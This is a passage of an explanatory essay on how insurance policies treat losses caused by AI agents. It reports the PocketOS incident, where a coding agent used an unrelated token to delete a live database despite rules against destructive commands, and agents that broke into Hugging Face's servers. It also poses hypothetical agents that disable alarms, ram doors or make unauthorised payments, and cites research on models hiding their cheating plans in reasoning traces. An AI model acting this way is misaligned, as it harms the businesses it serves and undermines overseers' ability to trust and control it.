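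A misread instruction is harder to classify. Suppose a manager writes, "Don't let the alarm wake anyone at night," meaning that alerts should go to the night desk, and the agent turns the alarm off. If the agent plainly misread the instruction, nobody at the warehouse ordered the alarm turned off, and the warehouse has a good argument under the California test. If the instruction could fairly mean "turn it off", the insurer will say that the manager deliberately ordered it, and that a mistake about the consequences doesn't help the warehouse, just as it didn't help the landowners in the tree cases. For the exclusion, the instruction is only evidence of the manager's state of mind, and neither reading suggests that the manager expected anyone to get hurt.

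In the last version, the agent writes in its reasoning that spoiled stock will have to be thrown away, that empty rooms need no cooling, and that the alarm must be off for the plan to work. The agent has chosen to damage the stock as a means to its goal. Under the standard exclusion, this changes nothing unless someone with authority read the text in time to act, even though it looks like the worst case for the warehouse. It might even help the warehouse in California, since destroying the customers' goods is much further from what the warehouse asked for. It would hurt the warehouse under a policy that defined the agent as an employee and excluded employees' deliberate acts, because the reasoning appears to show an intention to cause damage, which the insurer would otherwise struggle to prove.

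### How far to trust a reasoning trace

That insurer would still have to show that the written reasoning, or trace, reflected what produced the agent's behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, though both models are now old. In the same year, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without writing them down.

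In AISI's October replay, Mythos 5 claimed that its target was simulated, which contradicted the answers it usually gave when asked separately. A reassuring explanation in a trace may therefore be no more reliable than an excuse.

So a trace that contains no bad plan is weak evidence that the agent had none. A trace that sets out a plan the agent then carries out is much stronger evidence that it had one, though this can still be challenged. Mukherjee and Chang's comparison with company memos is imperfect, because a lawyer can cross-examine the author of a memo. A lawyer can question an agent too, but its answers may have little to do with why it acted.

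A better check is to rerun the agent many times from just before the decision, changing one fact at a time. AISI did this with its clarifications about the maintainer, and the simulated car scenarios use the same idea. For the warehouse, an expert could tell the agent that the cold rooms are already empty. If it switches off the alarm just as often, it probably did not do so to destroy the stock. The expert could then change the alarm so it no longer interferes with the night-time savings. If the agent now leaves it alone, saving energy was probably the reason. These tests need the same version of the model and a full record of what the agent had seen, so as soon as the warehouse learns of the loss, it should save its records and ask the developer to keep that version available.

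## Cyber, crime and property policies that ask what the wrongdoer intended

A business's liability claim is strongest when nobody there meant any harm, but to claim for its own losses, the business may need to show that someone did. For example, a shop claiming on burglary insurance must prove that a thief broke in, and it can't claim for stock the owner left on the pavement by mistake. Many cyber, crime and property covers similarly pay only if someone acted maliciously, dishonestly or without authority. An AI agent that does damage while trying to help may have done none of these.

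### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

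To do that it needed an access token, which works as a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane went back to a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

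When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including a ban on running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such explanations are weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent meant to delete something and was wrong about what it would delete.

Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, but told critics that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", as PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, although the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. For an insurer, the most important detail in Railway's account is that the request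 was "authenticated". The agent had a valid key, so Railway's system carried out the request.

### Authority, malice and plain failure in cyber policies

The deletion is a good test of real policy wording, though Crane does not mention an insurance claim. A cyber policy covers losses caused by any of several listed kinds of event, called triggers.

Unauthorised access is the trigger most people think of. A policy from the insurer Beazley (2026) covers a failure of computer security to prevent "Unauthorised Access or Use", which includes both access by an unauthorised person and the use of computer systems "in an unauthorised manner". The second part helps PocketOS because it had created the token for a different purpose, its rules banned destructive commands, and nobody had asked for a deletion. Similarly, a caretaker who uses a master key to empty a safe has used the key in an unauthorised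 manner, even though the lock worked.

The insurer can answer that a valid key gives authority, and US criminal law offers some support for that argument. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate, and the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal hacking statute, because his credentials entitled him to that information. But Beazley's wording differs from the statute's, and its reference to the manner of use looks wider. The insurer could also say that there was no failure of computer security, since the system did what PocketOS and Railway had set it up to do. PocketOS would reply that the failure was leaving such a powerful key where an agent could read it.

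A business's written rules for its agent would help it argue that the agent's act was unauthorised. A business that gives an agent broad access and no limits will find it hard to call anything the agent does unauthorised. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, a law firm's note, recommends keeping logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. Those logs would be the main evidence in a dispute about authority.

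Malice is a harder test for the policyholder to meet. A sample form from Chubb (2019) covers lost income only if a "Malicious Computer Act" caused the interruption, and the act must be "malicious or fraudulent". An agent trying to clear a credentials error is hard to call either. The form also covers data recovery after a "Network Security Failure", which includes the failure to stop a malicious act but isn't limited to it. PocketOS might therefore recover the cost of rebuilding its records but not the income it lost in the meantime.

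The malice requirement can also hurt the claim of a business that someone else's agent attacks. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent behind the July intrusion, and an insurer using this form would quote him to contest a claim for lost income. The victim would answer that breaking into a stranger's servers is malicious whatever the purpose.

Some policies do not require a wrongdoer. Beazley's UK form also covers a "System Failure", meaning an "unintentional and unplanned interruption" of the insured's computer systems. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), a specimen form for the UK market, covers malicious and operational failures separately, and its operational cover includes outages caused by administrative or programming errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) argues that cyber wording "assumes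 an intruder" and that a case like PocketOS's may therefore not trigger cover. That fairly describes Chubb's income cover, but not the Beazley and Tokio Marine HCC forms.

Beazley's definition has no phrase like "from the standpoint of the insured", so an insurer could argue that an interruption was intentional because the agent intended it. PocketOS could reply that even the agent, by its own account, did not mean to take down the live service. The insurer's argument would be harder to answer if an agent shut down a server on purpose because the server was in its way.

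A more serious difficulty for PocketOS than intent is that its database sat on Railway's computers. Beazley's system failure cover excludes the interruption of third-party systems, and a separate cover applies to unplanned interruptions of a supplier's systems. An insurer would say that Railway had no interruption, because its platform kept running and carried out a customer's command. Tokio Marine HCC covers a supplier's outage if the cause was accidental damage to hardware or electronic media, or the supplier's own operational mistake, but here the mistake came from the customer's side. PocketOS could argue that it leased and operated the database itself, which would bring the loss back under the main cover. Otherwise, neither the main cover nor the supplier cover applies to a business's own error on somebody else's computer. Because so many businesses run agents on rented cloud systems,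 this gap may matter more in practice than the argument about malice.

Tokio Marine HCC pays for data recovery when a system failure destroys data, but at PocketOS the data was destroyed first, and that caused the failure. Beazley's US wording pays for data recovery only after a security breach, so PocketOS would again have to argue about authority.

A deployer has a much easier claim when its agent exposes personal data. Chubb's form covers the cost of responding when an insured fails "to properly handle" protected information, even if there was no attacker. Beazley's definition of unauthorised disclosure covers disclosure that the organisation did not authorise and that nobody in its "Control Group" knew about or accepted. If an agent emailed a customer list to the wrong address, the disclosure would probably fit both wordings.

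Cyber cover may also help when an agent attacks outsiders. Tokio Marine HCC's liability section covers the failure to prevent malicious code from spreading from the insured's systems to someone else's. But cyber cover would not help in the warehouse case, because all three forms exclude damage to tangible property and, with small exceptions, bodily injury.

### What insurers told Reuters

In August 2026 Reuters asked insurers how they would treat losses of this kind. Its report, published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), found that most were clarifying how existing wording applies to AI and few were adding exclusions.

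QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier", and its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses stay within the cyber policy. That should reassure a business whose attacker uses AI, but the parties would dispute whether the PocketOS deletion was a conventional incident. Beazley said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said only that insurers will need to keep reviewing their wording.

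Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla AI, said that some losses caused by agents "will absolutely fall within cyber policies". He said the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla sells cover for AI failures, so it gains if buyers worry about gaps in their other policies, but the Chubb form suggests that they have some reason to worry.

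Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which supplies data and policy forms to insurers, said that if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may say it was not a cyber event. Morgan Lewis similarly distinguishes a recognisable cyber incident from a poor decision within the agent's authority, and suggests that the poor decision may belong under E&O or crime cover. An executive's statement to a reporter does not bind the insurer, so a business that wants QBE's reading should ask for it in an endorsement.

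### Crime cover and the well-meaning agent

Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent has to keep deliveries on schedule. When a supplier threatens to stop shipping, the agent sends it a $400,000 deposit from an account that staff had reserved for tax. Nobody at the wholesaler approved the payment. The supplier then goes bust, and the money is lost.

Employee theft cover pays when an employee unlawfully takes the business's money or property. The standard US form defines an employee as a natural person whom the business pays and has the right to direct. An AI agent meets only the last condition. Tokio Marine HCC's cyber form defines an employee more loosely, as "any individual" whose labour the business engages and directs, but "individual" still most naturally means a human being.

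Adding AI agents to the definition by endorsement would not get the wholesaler's loss covered, because the agent took nothing for itself or anyone else in the sense that theft requires. Older wordings explicitly limit cover to dishonest acts that an employee commits with the "manifest intent" both to cause the employer a loss and to obtain a financial benefit for the employee or for someone the employee chose. Much of the case law concerns bank staff who made reckless or irregular loans. Some courts require proof that the employee's purpose was to cause the loss, while others accept proof that the loss was substantially certain to follow. The purchasing agent fails the purpose test and probably the substantial-certainty test too, since it expected the wholesaler to get its goods.

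Computer fraud cover concerns fraud by outsiders. In *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat’l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA*, an opinion by Judge Rivera (2015), the New York Court of Appeals decided what kind of fraud one common wording covers. Universal American ran private health plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Doctors and other providers submitted their bills directly to its computer system, which approved and paid most of them without human review. Within months of buying the cover, Universal had lost more than $18 million to bills for treatment that nobody had received.

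Universal's policy covered loss resulting directly from "a fraudulent entry of Electronic Data" into its system, with a limit of $10 million and a deductible of $250,000 for each loss. Universal argued that entering false bills was a fraudulent entry. The court held that "fraudulent" described the act of gaining access, not the data, so the policy covered hacking but not false bills submitted by providers who were authorised to use the system.

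The court found support in the heading, "Computer Systems Fraud", and in an exclusion for losses from fraudulent documents used to prepare the data or typed in by hand. If the parties had meant to cover false content, it reasoned, they would not have excluded this kind of it. The exclusion could also support the opposite reading, because nobody needs to exclude something that the policy never covered. All the participating judges nevertheless agreed with the result. The court also distinguished a Connecticut case about a broader clause, which covered the use of "any computer" to fraudulently cause a transfer. A trial judge there had found the clause ambiguous, although the parties later agreed to have the judgment vacated.

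*Universal American* makes it harder for a business that lets an agent pay bills to recover its losses. If the agent makes a foolish payment, it is an authorised user and there is no fraud. If a fraudster sends it a false invoice through the normal channel, the loss looks like Universal's, where an automated system accepted the false information it received. Prompt injection is harder to classify. The attacker uses an open channel, as the providers did, but takes control of the software instead of giving it false information. The court said that the cover was for violations of "the integrity of the computer system", and a hijacked agent fits that description reasonably well.

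Some policies separately cover payments that a fraudster tricks the business into making. In 2024, criminals used deepfake video calls to persuade an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, to transfer HK$200 million, about $25 million. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects insurers and policyholders to argue over whether such a transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. The criminals in the Arup case deceived a human employee, and policies can specify who must be deceived. Beazley's definition of a fraudulent instruction requires a message intended to mislead "an Insured", who then relies on it in good faith. Tokio Marine HCC's requires the fraudster to induce the company, an executive or an employee, "acting in good faith", to make the payment.

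If only an AI agent read the message, the insurer can argue that no insured relied on it. The business would reply that a company always acts through something, in this case its software. The business's argument seems stronger, particularly under Tokio Marine HCC's wording, which lists the company separately from its staff. But a business that replaces a payments clerk with an agent could still face a dispute over a fraud that its policy would plainly have covered if the clerk had been deceived.

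### Property policies, vandals and dishonest staff

Suppose the refrigeration agent also directs the warehouse's driverless forklifts. A jammed door is letting warm air into a cold room, so the agent has a forklift ram it shut, which wrecks the door and its frame. The warehouse claims on its own property policy.

Cheaper property policies cover only the causes of loss that they list. The usual US list includes damage by vehicles, except those the insured owns or operates, so the warehouse would have to claim for vandalism. The standard definition of vandalism is "willful and malicious" damage, but courts do not always require spite. In *Georgitsi Realty v. Penn-Star* (2013), a developer kept excavating beside a Brooklyn apartment building after the city had ordered the work to stop, and the building cracked. The New York Court of Appeals held that this could count as vandalism even if the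 conduct was not directed at the building, provided that those responsible had consciously disregarded other people's interests to a wilful or wanton degree.

The warehouse would struggle to meet even that standard. A court would have to accept that software can consciously disregard anything, and the agent was pursuing the interests of the business whose door it broke. If an outsider had hijacked the agent to wreck the building, the outsider's malice would meet the standard.

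An all-risk policy is much better for the warehouse, which would not have to prove vandalism or any other listed cause. A standard exclusion applies to loss from dishonest or criminal acts by the insured, its employees, its "authorized representatives" or anyone to whom it entrusts the property. An AI agent is not an employee in the ordinary sense, for the same reasons as under a crime policy. "Authorized representative" is a closer fit for something that acts on the business's behalf with its permission, although the other terms on the list all describe people. In any case, ramming a door to save energy is not dishonest. The exclusion also does not apply to acts of destruction by employees and authorized representatives, so an insurer could still lose the claim after proving that the agent was one or the other.

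The insurer has a better chance with the standard all-risk form's exclusion for loss caused by the "acts or decisions" of any person, group or organisation, including a failure to act. Courts tend to read this exclusion narrowly. It doesn't mention software, so an insurer would have to argue that the agent's decision was really the warehouse's.

None of this would help PocketOS much. Standard property forms cover only $2,500 a year in electronic data losses unless the business buys more, and they exclude losses caused when an employee, or a firm hired to maintain a computer system, manipulates that system. An insurer might compare a coding agent to such a firm.

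### Conduct exclusions and whose conduct counts

PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, could also have claimed against it for the disruption to their weekend. Tokio Marine HCC's cyber form excludes customers' claims over failures in the insured's professional services, so these would normally go to a technology E&O policy. The agent's motive would matter little there, because the rental firms would allege that PocketOS had looked after their data carelessly, which is the kind of claim E&O insurance is meant to cover.

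Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers the people who run a company against claims about how they ran it. If the warehouse's shareholders sued its directors for leaving the agent unsupervised, the directors would claim under this policy. D&O and E&O policies both usually have a conduct exclusion, which removes cover for deliberate fraud, crime and illegal profit. The exclusion typically applies only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. Most cases settle before then, so the insurer often pays even when the claim involves allegations of such misconduct.

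The cyber forms contain different versions of the same clause. Beazley must keep paying for the defence until a final adjudication. Chubb can stop earlier, on a finding of fact or an "adverse admission" by the insured. Tokio Marine HCC can rely on an insured's own admission "in a proceeding or otherwise", and can then reclaim what it spent on the defence. An insurer that offered the PocketOS agent's written confession as an admission would have to show that the agent was an insured, and the agent confessed mostly to guessing.

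The delay protects only the cost of defending a claim. When a business claims for its own lost income or data, there may be no lawsuit, and then the insurer can invoke the exclusion without waiting for a judgment. Chubb's version is worryingly broad because it applies to any "intentional act, error or omission" by an insured. If a court treated the agent's deletion as PocketOS's own act, that wording would literally apply, though a court would probably resist reading it so literally.

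Conduct clauses also settle whose misconduct counts against whom. Under Chubb's form, one person's conduct never counts against another person. The company answers only for members of its control group acting within their roles. The group includes the chief executive, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. So if a junior engineer maliciously directed an agent at customers' records, the engineer would lose cover and the company would keep it. The list does not mention AI agents, but it extends to the "functional equivalent" of each post. If a company put an agent in charge of security in place of a human officer, its insurer could argue that the agent was part of the control group.

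Tokio Marine HCC's form defines an insured to include "any agent" acting on the company's behalf and under its supervision. This almost certainly means an agent in the legal sense, which software cannot be. If a court decided that the term did cover an AI agent, the AI agent's deliberate acts would fall within the exclusion, but the exclusion applies only to an insured that committed the conduct, joined in it or knew about it beforehand. The company would therefore keep its cover unless the court also treated the AI agent's act as the company's own.

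The table applies when no person at the business wanted or expected the harm, no outsider interfered with the agent, and the policy has no AI exclusion.

| Policy | Whose intent matters | Likely result for a well-meant but harmful act by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | The insured's | Covered where courts look at the result; disputed in California |
| Cyber, unauthorised use | Nobody's, but the agent's authority matters | Uncertain; better for the business if it had written limits on the agent |
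| Cyber, malicious act | Whoever interfered with the system | Probably no cover |
| Cyber, system failure | Probably the insured's, though wording may not specify | Probably covered on the business's own systems; doubtful on a supplier's |
| Crime, employee theft | The employee's | No cover |
| Crime, computer fraud | The fraudster's | No cover |
| Property, listed causes only | The vandal's | Probably no cover |
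| Property, all-risk | That of the insured, its staff and its representatives | Probably covered if the damage is physical |
| Technology E&O | The insured's | Probably covered for clients' financial losses |
| D&O | Each director's own | Probably covered, including defence costs |

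## What the silent cyber disputes decided

The wording in most of these policies is older than AI agents, so courts will have to apply it to events its drafters never considered, as they already have with malware and hacking. Insurers use the term "silent cyber" for cyber losses under policies that were written for other risks and don't clearly cover or exclude them.

The most expensive example was NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017. It was a destructive attack that looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files for ransom. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* puts the reported damage at more than $10 billion. PCS, which estimates insurers' losses from large events, put insured losses at more than $3 billion, 90% of them silent cyber, according to the trade publication Intelligent Insurer. A business whose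 computers stop working will look for cover in every policy it owns, including any all-risk property policy, which covers whatever it doesn't exclude.

There are few court decisions on silent cyber, and they did not consistently favour either side. The side that needed old policy wording to apply to a new kind of event did badly, whether it was an insurer relying on an exclusion or a policyholder relying on a promise of cover.

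### The purpose of a distant attacker

Merck, an American pharmaceutical company, used a Ukrainian accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to Ukraine's government. Attackers hacked the program's maker and hid malware in its updates, which a Merck server in Ukraine downloaded automatically. On 27 June 2017 NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, and it eventually reached more than 40,000. The law firm K&L Gates (2023) puts Merck's insurance claim at more than $1.4 billion.

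Merck had 26 all-risk property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Some insurers settled early, but the other eight, with $699,475,000 at stake, continued to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, which decided *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* in 2023. The policies defined physical loss or damage to include the corruption of data, and they covered income lost through a computer failure if it resulted from "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED". The court accepted that Merck's claim fell within both clauses unless an exclusion applied, so it did not examine whether the attackers had targeted Merck specifically.

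The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. They had to prove it applied. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with "high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm.

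The court rejected that reading. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a commercial supplier of accounting software was too far removed from any war or military objective. The court did not decide who launched the attack, because the exclusion would not apply whether it was a government or a private criminal.

Two older cases that the court discussed show that the purpose of the act that caused the loss matters under such clauses. During the Vietnam War, an unidentified aeroplane dropped a flare that drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon and burned it. Nobody suggested that the crew had aimed at the plant, but the flare was part of a military operation, so the exclusion applied. In the other case, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The war explained why they were sailing together, but their war-risk insurance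 did not cover the loss.

So these clauses depend on the kind of operation that caused the loss, not on whether anyone meant to harm the insured. A military AI agent that wiped the wrong company's servers would resemble the flare. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and had no government behind them, so an exclusion like Merck's would not apply to Hugging Face's losses, although most people would call the break-in an attack.

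The trial judge in *Merck* had also criticised the insurers because they knew about cyberattacks and "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion. The appeal court agreed that it did not apply, but declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the argument was due, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

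Mondelez, a snack company, had a similar dispute with Zurich in Illinois. It claimed more than $100 million after NotPetya disabled 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops. By Mondelez's account, Zurich refused the claim, then withdrew the refusal and promised a $10 million part payment that it never made. Zurich's exclusion used the same phrase, "hostile or warlike action", but its causal wording was wider than in Merck's policies. As reproduced in a presentation for the European Law Institute (2022), it excluded loss that such action "directly or indirectly" caused, whatever else contributed. The wider wording might have helped Zurich if NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine that reached Mondelez by accident, but Zurich would still have had to show that the attack was hostile or warlike.

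According to Ferland in *Cyber Insurance*, Zurich first had to show that a government or someone acting for one was probably responsible for the attack. Britain and the United States had publicly blamed Russia, which denied it, but their intelligence agencies were unlikely to hand over classified reports for a private contract dispute. Zurich then had to show that the attack was an act of hostility or war rather than an ordinary crime. Ferland thought this would be harder, because the policy expressly covered damage from the "malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", and Zurich's reading would have removed much of that cover.

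No court ruled on these arguments. The parties announced a settlement on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms.

An insurer that has to prove an AI agent's purpose will often have better evidence than Zurich, which could not read the attackers' orders. The agent's deployer usually has its instructions and at least part of its transcript.

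### Who published Sony's data

In April 2011 hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation online services and exposed the personal information of tens of millions of users. More than 50 class actions followed. Sony asked Zurich to defend it under Coverage B of its CGL policy, the part that insures against listed wrongs such as libel and invasion of privacy. One of them was "oral or written publication in any manner" of material that violates a person's right of privacy.

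Justice Jeffrey Oing of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled for Zurich on 21 February 2014. According to Cozen O'Connor's *PlayStation Problems* (2014), he ruled immediately after hearing argument. In the ruling, quoted in Insurance Journal (2014), Oing accepted that opening up the stored data amounted to publication, but the hackers had done it, and "there is no way I can find that Sony did that". He read the policy as covering only publication by the policyholder, and took the words "in any manner" to describe how someone publishes the material, not who does it.

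Oing's ruling has limited weight. A federal judge in California had found cover under a CGL policy in late 2013, after a breach involving about 20,000 patients' hospital records. Sony appealed Oing's ruling, and the parties settled in April 2015, after the appeal court heard argument but before it ruled. Linda Kornfeld, an insurance recovery lawyer, told Insurance Journal (2015) that the ruling should remain "an outlier".

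Suppose, though, that the warehouse's AI customer-service agent posts a client's private records on a public website, with no hacker involved. The warehouse installed and instructed the software that published them. If Oing's reading is right, the warehouse would want the court to treat the agent's act as its own, whereas in a California dispute about an "accident" it would want the court not to.

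The warehouse could usually keep the two arguments separate, because Coverage B does not require an accident. Coverage B has its own intent exclusion, which applies if the insured caused the publication knowing that it would violate someone's rights. That exclusion should not apply if nobody at the warehouse knew what the agent was about to post.

### Whether data can suffer physical damage

Property policies usually pay for "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. When an attacker locks or erases files, the computer may look the same as before.

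National Ink & Stitch, an embroidery and screen-printing business in Maryland, lost access to its designs and most of its software in a ransomware attack in December 2016. It paid one bitcoin, but the attacker demanded another. A security firm got its computers running again, but the protective software slowed them down, and traces of the virus probably remained. National Ink claimed the cost of replacing the whole system. Its insurer, State Auto, replied that National Ink had lost only intangible data and still had working computers.

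In *National Ink and Stitch v. State Auto Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (2020), Judge Stephanie Gallagher of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for the insured business on two grounds. She reasoned that the policy listed "data stored on such media" as covered property and included software in the heading, so under its terms data and software could suffer physical loss. The computers themselves were also damaged, because they were slower and less reliable. Gallagher cited a Kentucky case in which a hospital's data storage had overheated but still worked, and the court counted its loss of reliability as physical damage.

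EMOI, an Ohio company that supplies software to medical offices, had a similar attack in September 2019. It paid three bitcoins, then worth about $35,000, and recovered most of its files, though not its automated phone system. Its policy covered "media", defined as materials such as film, tape and disks. The definition also included "computer software and reproduction of data contained on covered media".

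In *EMOI Services, L.L.C. v. Owners Insurance Company* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled unanimously for the insurer. It held that software has no physical existence and so cannot suffer physical loss or damage. It read the policy to cover software only if the disk or other object holding it was also physically damaged, and the attack had harmed no hardware.

The wording explains part of the difference. National Ink's policy listed data as a separate kind of property, while the Ohio court tied EMOI's software to the media containing it. But the judges also disagreed about what software is. Gallagher quoted an earlier judge's point that a computer stores information by rearranging atoms or molecules on a disk, so erasing it is a physical change. The Ohio court saw software as a set of instructions with no physical presence of its own. Its ruling settles the question for similarly worded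 policies under Ohio law, whereas Gallagher was a federal judge predicting what Maryland's courts would decide.

Neither decision depended on the attacker's motives, so the same arguments would apply if an AI agent erased the files by mistake. The closest precedent may be *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), on which State Auto relied. An employee accidentally crashed a company's database, and the company claimed the cost of rebuilding it and lost income. A California appeal court held that losing data without any damage to the storage equipment was not a direct physical loss. PocketOS would have faced that argument under a property policy with similar wording. The location of its database would also have been a problem, because the policies in *National Ink* and *EMOI* covered property at the insured's stated premises and PocketOS's database was on its cloud provider's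 computers.

Gallagher's second ground could help a business whose agent leaves its systems running but no longer trustworthy, for example by changing hundreds of settings without recording them. The business could argue that it had lost reliability, as the hospital did. An insurer would answer that reversing the changes is software repair, and in Ohio that argument would probably defeat the claim.

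### A ransom the business chose to pay

G&G Oil, an Indiana company, also paid nearly $35,000, but it claimed under a crime policy. In November 2017 ransomware locked its computers. The company consulted the FBI, negotiated with the attackers and regained access after paying four bitcoins. Its crime policy covered losses that followed directly from someone using a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. The insurer, Continental Western, pointed out that G&G Oil had declined hacking and virus cover in another part of the policy. The Indiana Supreme Court did not think this settled the claim, because each part had to be read separately.

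In its 2021 opinion, *G&G Oil Co. of Indiana, Inc. v. Continental Western Insurance Co* (FindLaw), the court began with fraud. It took "fraudulently cause a transfer" to mean "to obtain by trick". It thought some ransomware attacks would not qualify, because a hacker could get into a company with no safeguards without deceiving anyone. G&G Oil believed a deceptive email had let the attackers in but had not proved it, so neither side could win without a trial on that point.

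The insurer also argued that G&G Oil's decision to pay broke the link between the computer and the loss. The court disagreed. It required the loss to follow "immediately or proximately without significant deviation" from the use of a computer, and thought the payment looked more like one made under duress than a free choice. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the policy covered the loss.

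Under the fraud ruling, the easier a business's systems are to break into, the weaker its claim that anyone tricked it. The ruling is more generous than *Universal American*, where the New York court read different wording as covering only hacking. Using a hidden instruction to make an AI agent send money to a criminal sounds like obtaining it by trick, but a court would have to accept that someone can trick software. If nobody induced the agent to send the money to the wrong account, there is no trick and the cover does not apply.

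The ruling on directness could help a business whose agent responds to an attack. Suppose ransomware locks a company's files and an agent with authority over its accounts pays the ransom. If a human decision to pay didn't break the causal chain in *G&G Oil*, an agent's decision probably shouldn't either. The insurer would have a better argument if the company was under no real pressure, for instance because it had a good backup that the agent ignored.

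### How insurers and regulators responded

American insurers began changing their forms well before these cases ended. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policies, revised the CGL form in 2001 to state that electronic data is not tangible property, so losing it is not "property damage". In May 2014 it added exclusions for claims over the access to or disclosure of confidential information. Unless the warehouse had further cover, these exclusions would probably defeat its claim for the client records its agent posted.

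Goldberg Segalla's *A Watershed Moment for Cyberinsurance* (2015) argues that the new endorsements confirm that CGL policies were never meant to cover data breaches. A policyholder can argue that they suggest the opposite, as the exclusion in *Universal American* arguably did. The lawyer Robert Cattanach told Insurance Journal in 2014 that insurers had probably avoided litigating the question because they might lose. New wording can settle the question for later policies, but older ones remain open to argument.

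In the UK, regulators pushed the market to act. In 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, told firms to identify their silent cyber exposure and manage it, which they could do by charging for it, capping it or excluding it. In January 2019 the PRA asked them for action plans. That July Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers share large risks, announced that its insurers must state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule took effect in January 2020 for property policies covering the insured's own losses, and in stages until mid-2021 for other classes.

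The PRA and Lloyd's required clarity, which an insurer could provide by excluding cyber losses altogether. Some of the resulting clauses still depend on what somebody meant to do. A clause that London insurers had used since 2003, mainly in marine and energy policies, excluded loss from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". On a natural reading, it would not apply to an AI agent that damaged a machine while trying to save electricity.

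In 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for Lloyd's insurers, published a property clause that excludes most cyber losses. The clause still covers a fire or explosion that results from a computer error or failure, unless the fire or explosion is connected with an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act involving a computer.

Suppose the warehouse's agent runs a compressor past its permitted hours to cool the rooms while electricity is cheap, and the motor catches fire. The warehouse will call this a computer error, but the insurer will call it an unauthorised act, which under this clause need not be malicious. The insurer can cite the warehouse's written limit on running hours as evidence, although the same kind of limit would help the warehouse show unauthorised use under a cyber policy.

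War exclusions changed too. After Mondelez settled, the lawyer Vince Vitkowsky told Insurance Journal (2022) that insurers needed to update these clauses in all lines of business to deal expressly with state-sponsored cyberattacks. Lloyd's had already decided that, from 31 March 2023, stand-alone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the insured would decide which state was responsible.

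Some of the Lloyd's Market Association's model clauses let the insurer rely mainly on a government's public attribution of the attack, which would have removed much of Zurich's difficulty with proof. The new exclusions depend on who backed the attack and how much damage it did, so an insurer no longer has to persuade a court that malware was "warlike". These exclusions don't apply to a business's own AI agent unless it is acting for a state.

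### How far the comparison extends to AI

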